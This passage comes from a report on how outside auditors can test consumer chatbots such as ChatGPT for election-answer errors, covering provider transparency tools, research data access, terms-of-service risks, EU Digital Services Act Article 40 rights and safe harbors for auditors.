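- how the auditors set the location, including the network and the country of the account
- the dates, the number of runs and any change that appeared in the daily set
- the number of refusals, technical failures and blank answers, each counted separately
- the grading guide, what the graders knew about each answer and how often they agreed
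- a margin of error that allows for repeated and related questions
- where to find the raw answers
- who paid for the audit, and what the provider said in reply

### What outsiders can't find out alone

The team could do all of this and still not know why the Spanish answers were worse. The provider might have sent Spanish questions to a cheaper model, or the search service might have returned older pages. Wang, Baumann and colleagues argue that neither API tests nor interface tests let outsiders see these steps.

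Four kinds of help from providers would fill much of this gap:

- A version identifier is a code attached to each answer that changes whenever the model, the hidden instructions or the search settings change. It doesn't have to reveal what they contain.
- A change log lists the date and general nature of each update.
- A research account gives auditors permission to automate their questions and a way to set the user's location and history.
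- A full-product endpoint is an API that runs the whole consumer chatbot, with its hidden instructions, memory, search and filters, and ideally lets researchers turn these off one at a time.

With a full-product endpoint, the team could ask the Spanish questions with search on and then off, and find out within a day whether search was the cause.

A company that knows about a test can prepare for it, which is the argument against relying on such help. An employee might improve the election answers for the research accounts, or the company might run a more stable version there. Some companies would like to run the tests themselves. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes meetings in which platforms were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and the platform test them, a model known as "independence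 by permission". The researchers would then have to trust the platform's account of its own product.

This objection applies to research accounts and special endpoints, but hardly at all to version identifiers and change logs. If every user's answer carries a version identifier, the company doesn't learn from it who is conducting an audit. Providers could therefore offer both without weakening auditors' independence, and auditors would no longer have to guess whether a chatbot had changed between October and January.

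Auditors can also check a special endpoint against the ordinary product. Suppose they send all 7,200 questions through the endpoint and quietly repeat 360 of them through ordinary accounts. If chance alone changes the grade in 9.6% of pairs, the margin of error for the difference in error rates is about 3 points. Auditors would very likely catch a company that cut its error rate from 14% to 7% for researchers, but probably not one that cut it to 12%.

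### When research data differ from what users see

Social media companies already give researchers special access to data, but this data has misrepresented what users see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one simulated user on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. Both accounts mostly viewed political posts. The researchers recorded over 4,000 recommended posts, then looked for them in the tools Meta and TikTok offer approved researchers.

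Bekavac and Mayer could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For those posts, the tools supplied 17% of the data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser and 42% of those that Instagram sends. The missing fields seem to include fact-checking labels and signs that the platform had limited a post's reach, though Bekavac and Mayer had to infer this from the field names.

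The Instagram figure is probably out of date, because it closely matches the effect of an old rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the posts in the sample. That is a large improvement, but researchers could mistake a change in Meta's rules for a change in what people post.

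By early March 2025, 54% of the political posts on TikTok were still online, compared with 79% of the others. If 10% of the posts in a feed had been political, a researcher who looked later would report a share of about 7%. Users deleted some of these posts themselves, so TikTok did not cause all of the loss, but the result would still mislead anyone who relied on the research tool alone.

The study compared social media posts, which exist before a researcher looks for them, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to each question. Its percentages therefore can't be used to predict how well research access to ChatGPT would work. But some of the platforms' conditions would clearly damage a chatbot audit. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, so asking 7,200 questions would take more than seven weeks. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is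 no longer available. A similar rule for chatbots could force auditors to destroy their evidence of an error once the provider had corrected it.

Bekavac and Mayer want the law to let researchers collect public data themselves, partly to check what the platforms provide. They suggest that companies could ask researchers to use registered accounts or approved network addresses. That might work for checking whether a public post is missing from a database. But in a chatbot audit, the company would know which questions were part of the test, so the team would still need some unregistered accounts.

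### Inside access

Brundage and colleagues propose much deeper access. Their auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims using confidential information, such as training details, internal records and staff interviews. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from the best current practice to a level at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level for leading AI companies in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the top two not yet feasible.

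Under the proposal, access alone isn't enough to make an audit trustworthy. Companies now usually give evaluators access under private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The proposal therefore includes disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor.

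The proposal focuses on risks such as misuse, theft of models and harmful errors, and doesn't give a method for measuring how often voters get a wrong deadline. But one of its rules would suit an election audit well. Each finding should be published with the conditions under which it is valid, and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. With version identifiers, the team could publish its 14% figure as valid for one version of the chatbot, and readers would know when it no longer applied.

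Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. It is unclear whether either arrangement covers the accuracy of the answers consumers get in everyday use.

### Terms of service

The team's plan to automate 36 accounts would probably break OpenAI's rules. Its terms for EU users, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, forbid "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output" and getting around rate limits. OpenAI could close the accounts during the audit, as TikTok did with some of the accounts in the repeat audit by Mosnar and colleagues.

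Typing the questions by hand should avoid the ban on automation, though invented accounts might break other rules. At two minutes each, 7,200 questions would add 240 hours of work, and running the conditions simultaneously would take 36 people. The smaller designs are more practical to run by hand, since 400 questions would take about 13 hours.

A lawsuit is a more serious risk than a closed account, particularly for a small organization. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* reports that some platforms alluded to possible legal action in meetings with researchers. Defending a lawsuit could cost a campaign group more than its audit did, even if the group won.

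### Does EU law give researchers access to chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Only Google Search and Bing were in that category before (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The designation applies to ChatGPT, so it doesn't help someone who wants to audit Claude.

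Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two kinds of access. Under Article 40(12), researchers can obtain, without formal vetting, data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections. Neither right applies to ChatGPT until January 2027.

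Researchers outside the EU can also apply, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), if they belong to a nonprofit institution and study risks to the EU. A study of mail ballots in Arizona wouldn't qualify on its own, but the same design could if it covered voters in Ireland or Germany.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it searches the web for some answers but not others. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) repeats an example from Politico, in which a request for the names of local candidates should fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider this unsettled. The decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI also has to assess. *Between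 search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had argued for classifying ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform.

A law that strictly separated search from chat would be awkward for auditors. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that users no longer have to choose a search mode, because ChatGPT determines when to search. Three runs of the same question could therefore produce two answers with a search and one without. If the law covered only searches, researchers might have a right to data about only two of the three answers.

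The right to public data may also be of little use in a chatbot audit, because a chatbot's answer is usually visible only to the person who asked. The DSA doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible data", and Bekavac and Mayer found that platforms interpret the phrase for themselves. Some platforms meet their duty by giving researchers permission to collect data automatically. The team could ask OpenAI for the same permission, but it isn't clear that OpenAI would have to agree.

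Internal data could be more useful. A vetted team might request the share of election questions that people ask in each language, so that it no longer has to guess how to weight the languages. It might also request the dates on which OpenAI changed the search system. AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. But as *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes, researchers have to request specific data without knowing what a company holds. A public list of the data each company keeps would make such requests much easier.

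The DSA could also make personalization easier to test. It requires very large services to offer at least one recommendation system that isn't based on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling, and that turning it off and using a temporary chat could meet the requirement. If so, OpenAI would be legally required to offer a mode without stored memory, which auditors could use in their tests, although ChatGPT would still use whatever the person had revealed in the same conversation.

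Enforcement has been slow. The rules for requesting internal data took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. PPC Land reports that by the end of that year the German regulator had received eight applications for access under Article 40, six of which had been withdrawn. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and it fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers too little access. But the Commission took two years from designating the shopping site Temu to fining it for a different kind of breach. A team planning to study a 2027 election therefore can't count on an access dispute being settled before the vote.

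### Safe harbors for auditors

A safe harbor for research would protect auditors from lawsuits or account bans if they followed agreed rules. In platform law, the same term means a rule that protects companies from liability for what their users post.

Brundage and colleagues call on lawmakers and AI companies to create safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would limit the protection to auditors who follow established good practice, and they warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. For a voting audit, such rules might limit how many questions a team sends per hour, forbid collecting other people's data and require prompt warnings about dangerous errors, three conditions the team's plan already meets.

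A company could protect outside auditors by adding an exception to its terms of service, without waiting for a new law. If auditors had to register their accounts in advance, they could not test unannounced. A better exception would let them identify themselves after collecting the answers, when the company could still check that they had followed the rules but could no longer change the answers.
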